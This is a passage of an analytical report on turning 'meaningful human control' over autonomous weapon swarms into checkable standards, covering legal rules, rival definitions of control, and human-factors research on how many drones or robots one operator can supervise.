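# Measurable standards of human control for autonomous weapon swarms

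## Autonomous weapons, swarms and what makes a standard checkable

An autonomous weapon, once activated, identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used simple autonomous weapons for decades, mostly against missiles and radars. They are now testing groups of drones that coordinate among themselves while one person oversees the whole group. Governments have argued for more than ten years about how much human control such weapons need, chiefly under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where decisions require consensus. The goal is usually called "meaningful human control", the idea that people, and not only machines, should determine and answer for each use of force. Most states accept some version of that idea but disagree about what it requires. Part of the disagreement might be easier to settle if human control could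 be defined as conditions that an inspector can check, such as a maximum number of drones per person or a minimum number of seconds before a strike.

### Weapon and swarm

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, describes how an autonomous weapon works. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, speed or radar signals. The weapon attacks when the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who switched it on has at most chosen the profile, and does not know exactly which vehicle the weapon will hit, or when or where.

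A weapon does not need artificial intelligence to fit this description. Landmines fit it, as do some loitering munitions (drones that circle an area until they find a target, then crash into it) and the automatic guns that defend ships against missiles. A drone that only navigates by itself does not fit, nor does one that homes in on a target a person has picked. The news outlet Anews makes the same point about remotely operated drones, because a human may make every decision about force.

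The definition leaves some cases unclear. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in the American forces, has a nearly identical definition but does not apply to mines. Its definition also depends on what a weapon *can* do once activated, rather than what its users let it do. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American arms company Anduril that can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, though the company says an operator makes the final call on each attack. The same machine could count as an autonomous weapon one day and not the next, with no visible change to the hardware. CCW delegations have negotiated their own characterisation, and the White House ordered a review of the American directive in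 2026, so the wording may change again.

A swarm is a group of machines that coordinate with one another and take direction as a group. Kayser and Pletsch (2023), in *Increasing complexity*, a study for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, point out that most of the "swarms" in public shows and military demonstrations are not true swarms, because a person steers the drones remotely or they follow a preprogrammed formation and route. In a true swarm, the drones exchange sensor data and change their behaviour in response. One drone may assign all the tasks, or the drones may divide them by voting or bidding. The person in charge gives an order to the group and may not know which drone will carry out which part of it.

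A mass launch of individually piloted drones is therefore not a swarm. Burak Oktenli, in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026), places Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web of June 2025 in this category, with reportedly one pilot for each of roughly 100 drones. Just Security, however, says the drones had enough onboard AI to carry on after losing the pilot's signal.

Some armed swarms are not autonomous weapons. Legion-X, a system from the Israeli company Elbit, lets air and ground vehicles search an area together, but an operator still had to approve each attack when Kayser and Pletsch wrote about it. They add that Elbit could later remove this requirement.

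Swarms are a particular concern because a swarm that flies far from its operator and carries several target profiles has few of the advantages of older defensive weapons. A ship's gun, for example, stays with its crew, who can see what is around them, and it fires at objects that few people would mistake for anything but a missile. The ICRC reports that militaries still use most autonomous weapons where no civilians are present, and that an operator supervises almost all of them in real time. In a swarm, one drone's error can also spread to the others.

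### Three ways to supervise

This report focuses on two roles, the commander and the operator. The commander decides that the weapon will be used and sets the limits of the mission. The operator supervises the machines during the mission and can approve, veto or redirect their actions. Operations also involve intelligence officers and legal advisers. In a small unit, one soldier may be both commander and operator, but the roles are still distinct because they are carried out at different times.

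Suppose a commander sends fifty armed drones into a valley to destroy mobile air-defence radars. There are three ways a person could supervise them.

The operator could approve each attack. A drone that finds a match sends back a picture of it and waits for approval. People in the field call this having a human "in the loop". Just Security roughly equates it with the American category of semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Under the working definition above, a swarm supervised this way is not an autonomous weapon.

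The American category also lets an operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, with a single decision. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a swarm is launched at a formation that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive leaves unclear whether the drones may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the group. "A person approved it" could therefore mean that someone looked at a single target and approved it, or that the approval was based on a picture that has since gone out of date.

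Alternatively, the operator could hold a veto. Each drone announces its attack and carries it out unless the operator stops it within an interval called the veto window. The human is then "on the loop", and the American term for such a drone is an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. If the operator is looking at another screen, or jamming cuts the radio link, drones that need approval don't attack, whereas drones subject only to a veto do, unless their designers made them abort when the link fails.

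The remaining possibility is for the commander to set limits before launch. For example, the drones may attack only radar vehicles, only inside one valley, for only forty minutes and at most six times. Nobody has to watch afterwards, and jamming does not defeat this kind of control if the limits are stored on the drones. Its weakness is that conditions in the valley can change. A column of refugees may arrive in minute thirty, and the limits do not account for them. Kayser and Pletsch note that some existing weapons force the user to set new limits for every mission, while others offer a few pre-programmed modes. They see an advantage in the first kind because the user has to think about the specific mission.

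Armed forces can combine these. The U.S. Department of Defense requires weapons to finish each engagement (one attack on one target) within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If a weapon can't do this, it must stop or ask the operator for further input. The ICRC wants both strict limits and effective human supervision.

### Three rules of law

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons and swarms. Oktenli at the Lieber Institute observes that it binds a commander who uses a swarm exactly as it binds one who orders artillery fire. Three of its rules matter most here.

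Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives. They may therefore target the radar vehicle in the valley, but not a civilian delivery van that gives off a similar heat signature.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The radar vehicle is still a military objective when its crew parks it beside a full hospital, but destroying it there may be unlawful.

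Precautions in attack require the people responsible to take feasible steps to spare civilians. If a school bus is passing the radar and will be gone in two minutes, and waiting has no disadvantage, they should wait.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), an earlier edition of the same paper, stresses that the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must judge its lawfulness themselves, and remain accountable for that judgement even when machines perform some of the technical tasks. A commander using an autonomous weapon does not know which strike will happen, so he or she has to assess in advance every strike that could happen, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. The ICRC concludes that nobody can do this unless strict constraints keep the number of possible outcomes small.

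### The five parts of a checkable condition

None of the three rules contains a number, and neither does the American policy standard, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security reports that in 2016 the United States described this vagueness as deliberate, arguing that the right level depends on the circumstances. That is a respectable reason, but the resulting standard is very hard to fail.

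A checkable condition has five parts:

- a quantity, meaning the thing that someone measures, such as seconds, machines or square kilometres;
- a threshold, the value that separates compliance from breach;
- a method of measurement, precise enough that two people who measure the same event get the same answer;
- a time of measurement, which might be a test before the weapon enters service, the mission itself, or an inspection of records afterwards;
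- a checker, someone with access to the measurement and the standing to act on it.

A condition stops working if any of its parts, such as the threshold, is missing, and sometimes nobody notices. The American requirement on time and area uses measurable quantities, minutes and square kilometres, but its threshold is whatever the commander and operator intended. A commander who intends twelve hours over an entire province therefore satisfies this clause as fully as one who intends ten minutes over a car park. The U.S. Department of Defense has an under secretary oversee work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the directive itself sets no figures. The ICRC likewise calls for limits on duration, scale and geographic scope but leaves the values to a future treaty.

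European law on lorry drivers shows what a complete condition looks like. The quantity is hours of driving in a day. The threshold is nine hours, or ten on no more than two days a week, according to the European Union's *EU rules for working in road transport*. The method is the tachograph, a device in the vehicle that records driving times, breaks, rest periods and speed, according to the European Union's *Employing road transport workers*. It records every trip, and employers must keep the records for at least a year. When the European Union adopted the rules in 2006, it wanted roadside inspectors to be able to establish what a driver had done that day and over the preceding 28 days. The checkers are national authorities, who can inspect the tachograph at the roadside or on company premises and impose penalties.

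A separate directive requires member states to carry out a minimum level of inspection. According to a summary on the legislative tracking site Parltrack, all but three member states reached the minimum number of checked working days in 2015 and 2016. The driving-time rules exempt army vehicles.

So the rule is about as checkable as a rule can be. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 561/2006 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2006) has the stated aims of improving drivers' social conditions and making roads safer, and it pursues them mainly by setting maximum driving times and minimum rest. No one measures whether the driver is awake, so hours at the wheel serve as a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure.

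Driving time is a proxy for fatigue that errs in both directions. A driver who slept badly and is nodding off in the second hour complies with the daily limit, while a well-rested driver who has been at the wheel for nine hours and five minutes, with no extension left that week, breaks it. Loading heavy goods all morning is tiring too, but it counts as working time rather than driving time, so legislators needed a second set of limits to cover it. People also adapt to whatever the inspector measures. To prevent abuse, the regulation had to fix the order in which drivers may take the parts of a split break.

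There is some evidence that a gap remains in practice. Decades after Europe began to cap drivers' hours, the European Transport Workers' Federation (ETF), which campaigns for drivers, cites a large study of its own in calling driver fatigue a "chronic disease" of road transport. This does not show that the cap fails, because fatigue might be far worse without it and some tired drivers may be breaking the rules. But it does suggest that a sector can have capped hours, recording devices and inspectors and still have tired drivers.

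The hours rule may still be a good one, because an inspector can find out from a lorry how long its driver drove last Thursday but not how alert the driver was. Whether hours are a good substitute for alertness depends on how closely the two are related, which has to be tested with evidence. The same is true of any number proposed for a swarm.

### Four families of measure

The simplest candidate measure is the human-to-system ratio, which is the number of people supervising divided by the number of machines they supervise. One person supervising fifty drones is a ratio of 1:50. The ratio is a proxy for the share of a person's attention that each machine could receive.

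Measures of time count the seconds a person has for each decision, or the length of the veto window. They show how much opportunity an operator has to think, which the operator may not use.

Attention is closer to what the law seems to require, but it is harder to observe. Testers can measure an operator's workload, the demand a task places on their limited mental and physical capacity. They can also plant errors and see whether the operator catches them or shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking.

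Limits set before launch cover the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They narrow the range of possible strikes that the commander has to judge beforehand, whereas ratio, time and attention concern the operator during the mission.

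## What meaningful human control requires

A cap on drones per person would be a proxy for meaningful human control, just as a cap on driving hours is a proxy for fatigue. The driving cap makes sense because everyone knows roughly what a tired driver is, but there is much less agreement about what meaningful human control is. Several groups have tried to define it, and their definitions differ in ways that affect which measures are worth having.

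### The origin of the phrase

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, turned the phrase "meaningful human control" into a demand that international law require such control over individual attacks. The organisation takes its name from the treaty article that obliges states to review the legality of new weapons. It usually gets credit for the phrase too, and Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a primer for an American think tank, trace the first use to its 2013 paper on British policy. However, Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, cite a writer on robotic warfare who used the phrase about a decade earlier.

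The 2013 paper set three requirements. The operator and the attack's planners need adequate information about the target area, the mission's aims, the weapon's likely effects, and why the system proposed a particular object as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what happens.

How demanding these requirements are depends on what counts as an individual attack. Article 36 accepted that one attack may include several target objects, but argued that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each call for timely thought about the target, the context and the effects. Fifty drones that hunt radar vehicles across a valley for forty minutes are probably carrying out multiple attacks of this kind, in which case a single decision at launch does not cover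 them, though someone who defines "attack" more broadly could argue that it does.

A year later the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars who want limits on military robots, proposed a stricter standard. The commander or operator must have full awareness of the target area and be able to notice and react to any changes since the attack was planned. He or she must take an active mental part in the attack, with enough time to think about the target and the harm the attack may cause. The standard also requires a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

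### Control as armed forces already practise it

Horowitz and Scharre think ICRAC's standard is unrealistic because most weapons in history would fail it. Someone firing a catapult, for example, didn't have full awareness of the target area and couldn't call back the stone. They argue that such a standard can't tell us what is new about autonomy. Instead, they look at weapons that people already use without controversy and ask what the users have in common.

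Horowitz and Scharre describe a fighter pilot who fires a missile at an enemy aircraft too far away to see. He may have only seconds to decide, he knows the target's position only from sensors and computers, and another computer steers the missile. They are confident that he is in control. They contrast him with a person in a room who fires a weapon by pressing a button whenever a light bulb comes on. Both people fire a weapon, but only the pilot has the information to judge whether the shot is lawful. He makes that judgment by combining the sensor data with what he knows about the missile, the possible targets and the general situation.

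They derive three components of meaningful human control from such cases. First, people make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. Second, they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. Third, designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and trainers have taught the operators how it behaves. No single person needs to have all the information. A pilot who bombs a fixed target may rely on the lawyers and staff officers who selected it, and each of them is accountable for their own part.

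Horowitz and Scharre deliberately leave the ability to abort out of these components. They say that requiring it would be infeasible and without precedent. In their view, a trained soldier who fires a missile he can't recall still controls it, because he understands what it will do.

Deriving the standard from accepted weapons is a sensible way to avoid outlawing weapons as simple as the slingshot. However, such a standard will be most reliable for weapons that resemble the accepted ones, and a swarm searching a valley does not closely resemble an air-to-air missile. The second component defines "sufficient" information as information that lets a person ensure lawfulness, but the primer does not explain how a tester would find out whether an operator had it.

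Horowitz and Scharre also leave open whether meaningful human control is a new legal rule or a way of complying with existing ones. A future swarm might obey the rules of distinction and proportionality more reliably than any soldier. If human control is only a means of compliance, there would be little need for it in such a swarm, but if it is a separate rule, the swarm could still be unlawful without it. The answer also determines whether a very low error rate could ever replace a human supervisor.

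### Responding to reasons, and tracing to a person

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven start from a theory that people are morally responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is in a relevant sense their own. They apply this theory to systems made up of people and machines. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a study of drone swarms that deals mainly with disaster response, sets out the two resulting conditions.

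The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people in charge and to the relevant facts. The presence of the refugees who walk into the valley in minute thirty is a reason to hold fire. The swarm tracks that reason if their arrival makes the drones hold fire, and it doesn't matter much whether an operator or the drones' own software stops them. Drones that can only recognise a radar signal, with nobody watching, do not track it.

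The tracing condition requires that the system's actions be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use. That person must understand what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must accept responsibility for its actions. A signed launch order is not enough if the person who signed it did not know how the drones choose targets.

This account is attractive partly because it does not tie control to a particular button or operator. Longo concludes that nobody has to direct every movement of every drone, so long as people and institutions control things like the mission's purpose, its limits and the morally important classifications. For swarms, this is more realistic than expecting one mind to have full awareness. However, this kind of control is hard to test. A tester can stage the arrival of refugees and see whether the drones hold fire, but there are indefinitely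 many reasons to hold fire, and passing ten staged scenarios is weak evidence about the eleventh.

### Three roles and five levels of control

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso, a professor of international law, and Tamburrini, a philosopher of science and technology, begin with the main objections to autonomous weapons and ask what a human would have to do to meet each one.

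One objection to autonomous weapons is that they will break the law in ways a trained soldier would not. Testers have tricked image-recognition software into identifying a school bus as an ostrich. Even a machine that makes fewer mistakes than people overall may make some that any person would have caught. The human must therefore act as a fail-safe to keep a malfunction from becoming an attack on civilians.

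Another objection concerns blame. Suppose an autonomous weapon does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it. Criminal law generally requires intent or knowledge, and it is possible that nobody had either. The commander did not foresee the strike, and the programmer never saw the battlefield. Amoroso and Tamburrini borrow a definition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich to show what has gone wrong. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order she can give such that:

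- if she gives it, the outcome occurs in all relevantly similar situations;
- if she does not give it, the outcome occurs in none of them.

The commander can know that she has this kind of control only if she is confident that the battlefield resembles the one she expects. The more cluttered and changeable the place, the less confident she can be, and the easier it is for her to say afterwards that she was not responsible for the result. Human control has to be tight enough to rule out that defence.

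The last and most contested of the three objections is about dignity. It holds that only moral agents should decide to kill, and that a machine is not one. The philosopher Susanne Burri replies that a lion hunting its prey shows no disrespect, and neither does a robot. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that this comparison reduces a decision about someone's life to a check on whether the target is legitimate. If they are right, accuracy alone can never be enough, because the objection would apply even to a machine that made no errors.

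They then reject the idea that a single formula could fit every weapon. The Dutch government's approach, which locates control in the planning stage, would leave a weapon unrestrained after launch even among civilians. A strict rule for everything would ban missile defences to which hardly anyone objects. Amoroso and Tamburrini propose "if-then" rules instead. The "if" part describes what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. The "then" part selects one of five levels of control, which they adapt from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

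1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests several targets and a person chooses among them.
3. A program selects the target and a person must approve it.
4. A program selects and attacks, while a person supervises and can abort.
5. A program selects and attacks within the mission that people set at the start, with no further human involvement.

At level 3, a human approves each attack. At level 4, a human can veto an attack, and at level 5, humans set limits before launch but nobody watches afterwards. The default is level 1 or 2, and states could agree on exceptions by treaty. For example, defences against incoming shells and missiles might operate at level 4. Level 5 counts as meaningful control only if the time and area are so narrow that a human really chooses the target.

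Amoroso and Tamburrini treat swarming as a reason to apply the default, because it makes a weapon's behaviour harder to predict. In the valley, a person who approves each target that a drone proposes would not meet the default, which requires a person to choose the targets. An army that accepted this would give up much of the speed that makes a swarm attractive, which may be why Amoroso and Tamburrini expect major military powers to resist a binding requirement of human control. There is some precedent for military caution, however. An early version of the British Brimstone missile could only search for targets by itself. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that this was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had the missile modified to let a person select the target by laser.

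### Human judgement instead of human control

The American directive has called for "appropriate levels of human judgment" since 2012, rather than meaningful control. Article 36 listed "appropriate" and "human judgement" among the terms that refer to the same or a similar idea, but the choice of words still makes some difference.

"Meaningful" control suggests a minimum below which there is no real control, whereas "appropriate" control has no set minimum and may be very little in some circumstances.

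The difference between judgement and control is more important. Judgement can be over before the drones take off. A commander might study the valley at six o'clock, correctly find no civilians there, and launch the drones. Refugees then arrive at half past six. She has exercised judgement, perhaps very good judgement, and the American wording leaves room to call it appropriate. Under ICRAC's standard, there is no meaningful control if nobody can stop the drones.

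Musco Eklund (2020), in *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, reports that the American position emphasizes predictability, so that the weapon does what people intended. But positions do not divide neatly by terminology. Horowitz and Scharre speak of control and do not require an abort function either, and the Swedish government told other delegations that people can exercise meaningful control before launch. The practical question is whether someone must still be able to intervene after launch.

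The American term, "judgment", also covers something that "control" can miss. An operator who has an excellent abort button but never thinks about whether to press it has mechanical control but exercises no judgement. Longo takes "appropriate human judgment" to mean that people keep the decisions that depend on context or moral choice and leave the rest to machines. That seems right, though incomplete, and any list of what control must ensure should include it.

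### Is the concept too vague to regulate with?

In her master's project at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, Musco Eklund compared how states and organisations defined meaningful human control. She found that the same themes recurred: control over the context of use, understanding of the weapon, understanding of the environment, predictability and reliability, supervision with the ability to intervene, accountability, and ethical considerations.

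The agreement covers the headings but not their meaning. For example, the ICRC wanted humans to have sufficient time to intervene, while an expert panel called iPRAW wanted intervention to be possible at any point. Sweden objected to requiring control at all times, because armies already use weapons that nobody can call off after launch. One such weapon is an artillery shell that releases smaller munitions over a target area, which detonate if their sensors detect a matching object. Musco Eklund concluded that meaningful human control was not yet defined well enough to support any regulation.

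The UN's disarmament research institute pointed out in 2014 that the law of war already contains many vague terms. It forbids weapons that cause "unnecessary suffering", for example, a term nobody has ever precisely defined. Musco Eklund answers that "unnecessary suffering" is a general principle for all weapons, whereas meaningful human control would restrict one category, and states haven't agreed on what belongs to that category either. A treaty requiring soldiers to "understand" their weapons would let each government decide what understanding means, and international law has no unified system of sanctions to correct those decisions.

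The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof defends the vagueness on other grounds. She argues that when every state has to consent, it is easier to agree on a progressive but vague principle and fill in the details over time. There is some evidence that this worked, at least as a start. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that by 2018 all five permanent members of the UN Security Council had accepted that humans must stay involved to some extent, although not all of them used the phrase "meaningful human control". China accepted the idea but complained in the same statement that the terms were too general.

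Crootof's defence explains how states came to discuss human control, but it does not show that they could write an enforceable treaty around it. Amoroso and Tamburrini favour the requirement, yet in *Filling the Empty Box*, which also appeared before Musco Eklund's study, they call it "little more than an empty box" in the debate as it then stood. Musco Eklund's verdict covers the debate only up to November 2019, but the problem she describes is general. If a treaty contains only the phrase "meaningful human control", an inspector has nothing to check. That is a reason to replace the phrase with more specific conditions, and Musco Eklund regards the recurring headings as a useful place to start.

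### What control must secure

The rival accounts of meaningful human control share a few requirements. A measure such as a ratio or a time limit is useful to the extent that it helps meet one of them.

- Understanding of the situation. Someone knows enough about the target, its surroundings and the weapon to judge whether the attack is lawful. Article 36 and Horowitz and Scharre both require this. ICRAC goes further and requires full awareness.
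- Time and ability to intervene. Someone can stop or change an attack when circumstances change, and has long enough to do it. ICRAC and the ICRC require it, and the fail-safe role in Amoroso and Tamburrini's model usually depends on it.
- Independent judgement. The person reaches his or her own view and could disagree with the machine. This is what the button-presser lacks in Horowitz and Scharre's example. It also underlies ICRAC's demand for active mental participation and the moral role in Amoroso and Tamburrini's model.
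- Predictable effects. The people responsible can say in advance, within reasonable bounds, what the weapon will do. Horowitz and Scharre support this through their demand for testing and training, and it is central to the American position. The tracking condition supports it in part, since a system that responds to people's reasons is less likely to surprise them.
- A person who can answer for the result. He or she knew enough, and had enough influence, for blame to be fair. Article 36, the tracing condition and Amoroso and Tamburrini all require this, and Horowitz and Scharre expect it to follow from informed decisions.

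The ability to intervene is the most disputed of the proposed requirements. Horowitz and Scharre are right that many ordinary weapons lack it, but a missile usually reaches its target soon after launch, while the shooter's information is still roughly accurate. The Israeli Harpy, which searches for radars to attack, can circle for up to nine hours according to Amoroso and Tamburrini, and a great deal can change on the ground in that time. The ability to intervene should therefore be a requirement for swarms that search for their targets.

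It is less clear whether more of one requirement can make up for less of another. Musco Eklund asks whether tight limits on the context of use could make a weapon so predictable that nobody needs to supervise it, and finds that the main participants disagree. Some trade-off of this kind seems reasonable, since a swarm that attacks for two minutes in an empty desert needs an abort button less than one that attacks for an hour near a town. But predictability alone does not make anyone accountable for the result, and Amoroso and Tamburrini insist that all three of their human roles must be filled every time.

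### An operator who cannot see what the sensors see

Suppose that the drones in the valley need approval for each attack. When one of them finds a match, the operator's screen shows a symbol on a map, the label "air-defence radar" and a button, but not the image or the sensor readings. The operator can take as long as she likes and can always refuse. She is conscientious, her superiors have told her that the system is reliable, and she approves every strike in good faith.

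In theory, this is strong control. A human is in the loop with the time and ability to intervene, and under the working definition the swarm isn't an autonomous weapon. But the control looks much weaker against the rest of the list.

The operator does not understand the situation, because a delivery van that the software has mislabelled looks exactly like a radar on her screen. Her judgement is not independent either, because her only evidence is the conclusion she is meant to check. Even a perfectly alert operator with no automation bias would do no better. Her approval also does not make the effects more predictable, because that depends on how well others tested the software.

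Her name is in the log, but she doesn't meet the tracing condition because she doesn't understand what the system is doing. Longo uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator in this position, who takes the blame for a failure that a much larger organisation produced. The people who could fairly answer for a bad strike are more likely to be those who chose the target profile, approved the screen or decided that she needed no images.

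The operator doesn't need to see everything the sensors see, but she does need some evidence that could count against the label. A fighter pilot can't see his target either, but he has other information that might tell him the sensors are wrong or that he shouldn't take the shot. The operator would also have a reason to refuse if a recent reconnaissance report placed three radars in the north of the valley and a symbol appeared in the south.

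Musco Eklund describes a real case with some of the same features. During the war in Chechnya, Russian aircraft bombed an area and killed civilians. The forward air controller was not at the scene and could not see the area or assess the targets, and neither he nor the pilot knew that the authorities had announced a humanitarian corridor that day. The European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had violated the right to life by failing to plan and carry out the operation with the necessary care. Musco Eklund likens the exchange between the controller and the pilot to pressing a button when a light comes on. The judgment shows that having people at each step was no defence when none of them had the information that mattered. It does not settle what the law of war requires of an operator, because the court was applying human rights law to a state.

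Amoroso and Tamburrini want weapons to display their data in a form that people can understand, along with the reasons for each proposed target. They concede that this is difficult for systems based on machine learning. Longo adds that displaying confidence scores may satisfy a formal demand for explanation and still leave the operator unable to verify anything. A label such as "Radar, 94 per cent" does not show the operator whether the target is a radar. An image from the drone would be better because it could show that the supposed radar is a van, but an operator supervising fifty drones would have to look at every image.

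## How many machines one person can supervise

An operator who looks at a picture before every attack can keep up with a few drones but not with hundreds. Roboticists have studied this limit for more than twenty years, mostly with search and inspection robots rather than weapons. Their usual measure is fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise at a stated level of performance. Olsen and Goodrich proposed it in 2003 in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*.

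### Neglect time, interaction time and waiting time

Fan-out depends on two durations. Neglect time is how long a machine works acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working acceptably again, including finding out what is wrong, deciding what to do and giving the command.

Suppose a drone can search for 90 seconds before it needs help, and helping it takes 10 seconds. Once the operator has dealt with the first drone, she has 90 seconds before it needs her again, which is enough to help nine others. She can therefore supervise ten drones, counting the first. In general:

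fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

The formula assumes that the drones need help one after another, never two at a time, and that the operator notices each request immediately and never rests. With ten drones, she is busy 100 per cent of the time. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed much worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. In this example, the operator passes that threshold when she supervises more than seven drones.

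Cummings and Mitchell correct the formula by adding waiting time, the time a machine spends in trouble before anyone starts to help it. A drone may wait because the operator is busy with another one. It may also wait because she has lost track of the situation and doesn't know that anything is wrong. Both kinds of waiting go into the denominator:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

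If each drone waits 8 seconds on average, the result is 90 ÷ 18 + 1, or six drones instead of ten. Cummings and Mitchell present even this as an upper limit, not a prediction. Queues also grow as the operator takes on more machines, so nobody can assume that a waiting time measured with four drones will be the same with forty.

They tested the correction on twelve people, nine of them serving officers or members of an officer-training corps. Each person supervised four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences, and had to change the plan when something unexpected happened. Each used one of four displays, with three people per display. The first display was a table of times, and the second was a timeline. The third was a timeline that also flagged upcoming busy periods and suggested changes. With the fourth, the computer armed and fired the weapons unless the operator vetoed it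 within 30 seconds.

Operators' failure to notice a problem caused 63 per cent of the waiting in the easier session and 72 per cent in the harder one. For example, some people forgot to fire at a target and left the drone circling. When Cummings and Mitchell included waiting in the formula, the estimated capacity for the harder session fell by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the display. It fell by 36 per cent even with the display on which the computer did the firing.

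The people who used the display with suggestions kept adjusting the schedule to prevent future busy periods, lost track of what was happening at the time, and could not effectively control their four drones. Only three people used each display, which is far too few to say which display is best, and Cummings and Mitchell warn against generalising from so small a group. But the experiment gives some reason to doubt that more help from a computer always lets one person supervise more machines.

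Fan-out also depends on what counts as working acceptably. Suppose the radar-hunting drones in the valley can fly for an hour without help, and each intervention takes 20 seconds. If they only have to stay on course, one person can supervise 181 of them by the basic formula. Now suppose a person has to look at every possible target, each drone finds one every ten minutes, and each look takes 20 seconds. The same person can then supervise only 31 of the same drones, and fewer if drones have to wait for attention.

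### Experiments with a few robots

In 2004, Olsen and Wood tested a variant of the basic formula in *Fan-out*, dividing activity time by interaction time. Activity time is how long a robot makes progress after a command, whether or not the user is watching it.

The researchers chose activity time because their first attempt to measure neglect time had failed. They had placed simulated robots at random, given them random goals, and timed how long they ran before arriving or getting stuck. These times were longer than those with real users, who expected problems and stepped in early, or didn't trust a robot with a distant goal and gave it a nearer one. So how long a machine goes unattended depends partly on how much its operator trusts it. This is a problem for using fan-out as a measure of control, because an operator who trusts the machines too much may supervise more of them than a careful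 one.

In the main experiments, groups of eight people raced for prize money. Each person directed simulated robots through a maze until the robots had touched all ten targets. There were eighteen robots, more than Olsen and Wood thought anyone could use. Fan-out was the average number of robots in motion. The simple robots drove straight towards their goal and stopped at the first obstacle. The bouncing robots tried to get around obstacles but became trapped in dead ends. The planning robots could detect nearby obstacles and work out a path past them.

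| Robot | 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles | 35% obstacles, low-resolution screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.84 | 1.46 | 1.12 |
| Bouncing | 3.36 | 2.94 | 2.47 |
| Planning | 9.09 | 5.11 | 3.97 |

Better robots raised fan-out by a factor of three to five. More obstacles lowered it, and so did a screen that forced people to scroll around the maze. When Olsen and Wood tripled the speed of the simple robots, fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89, which means people couldn't keep even one robot moving all the time.

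Olsen and Wood hypothesized a plateau after which additional robots bring diminishing returns. They drew a curve to illustrate it, supposed that it might lie somewhere between four and twelve robots, and decided that finding it would take too many trials. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) later credited them with finding the plateau at about eight robots.

Better evidence for a limit near eight comes from *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009), in which people controlled four, eight or twelve robots in a search-and-rescue task. Performance improved between four and eight robots and got worse between eight and twelve, while workload rose throughout. *Scaling effects in multi-robot control* (2008) reports the same pattern in a realistic simulation, though the two papers are similar enough that they may not be independent. With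 only three team sizes tested, the best number could also be six or ten. Both papers suggest a limit of eight to twelve robots for direct human control.

Other tasks give much lower numbers. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a search-and-rescue experiment in which fan-out was 2.30 when the robot could plan and 1.66 when it couldn't. By the basic formula, a robot that couldn't plan took up about 60 per cent of a person's time.

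Some tasks may have no plateau. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* reports finding such tasks with large swarms of simple robots that had no autonomy. A plateau arises when a person has to divide attention among robots, which may be mostly unnecessary if one command can move all of them. This could explain the apparent conflict with Olsen and Wood's results, in which the least capable robots had the lowest fan-out.

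Recent work on drones that need individual attention gives figures close to the older ones. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality table for supervising drone fleets, uses fan-out to choose its fleet size. In pilot studies, a drone needed attention about once every 263 seconds. About half of these interventions were take-offs after charging (5 seconds each), and the rest were route changes (about 51 seconds) and manual control (about 38 seconds). These timings imply a fleet of roughly nine to twelve drones, depending on how often each of the longer interventions occurs. This estimate is for planning an experiment and does not show that people can supervise that many drones well.

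### One person and about a hundred robots

In November 2021, robot swarms about ten times larger searched a mock town at Fort Campbell, an American army base. This was the last field exercise of OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report on one of the teams in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* and answer the title's question with an unqualified yes.

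Two people took turns directing the swarm. The team called them swarm commanders, though they mostly did an operator's job. Both had helped develop the system, had been on the project for four years, and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. Their performance is therefore evidence of what experts can do with a system they helped develop, and much weaker evidence of what a newly trained soldier could do.

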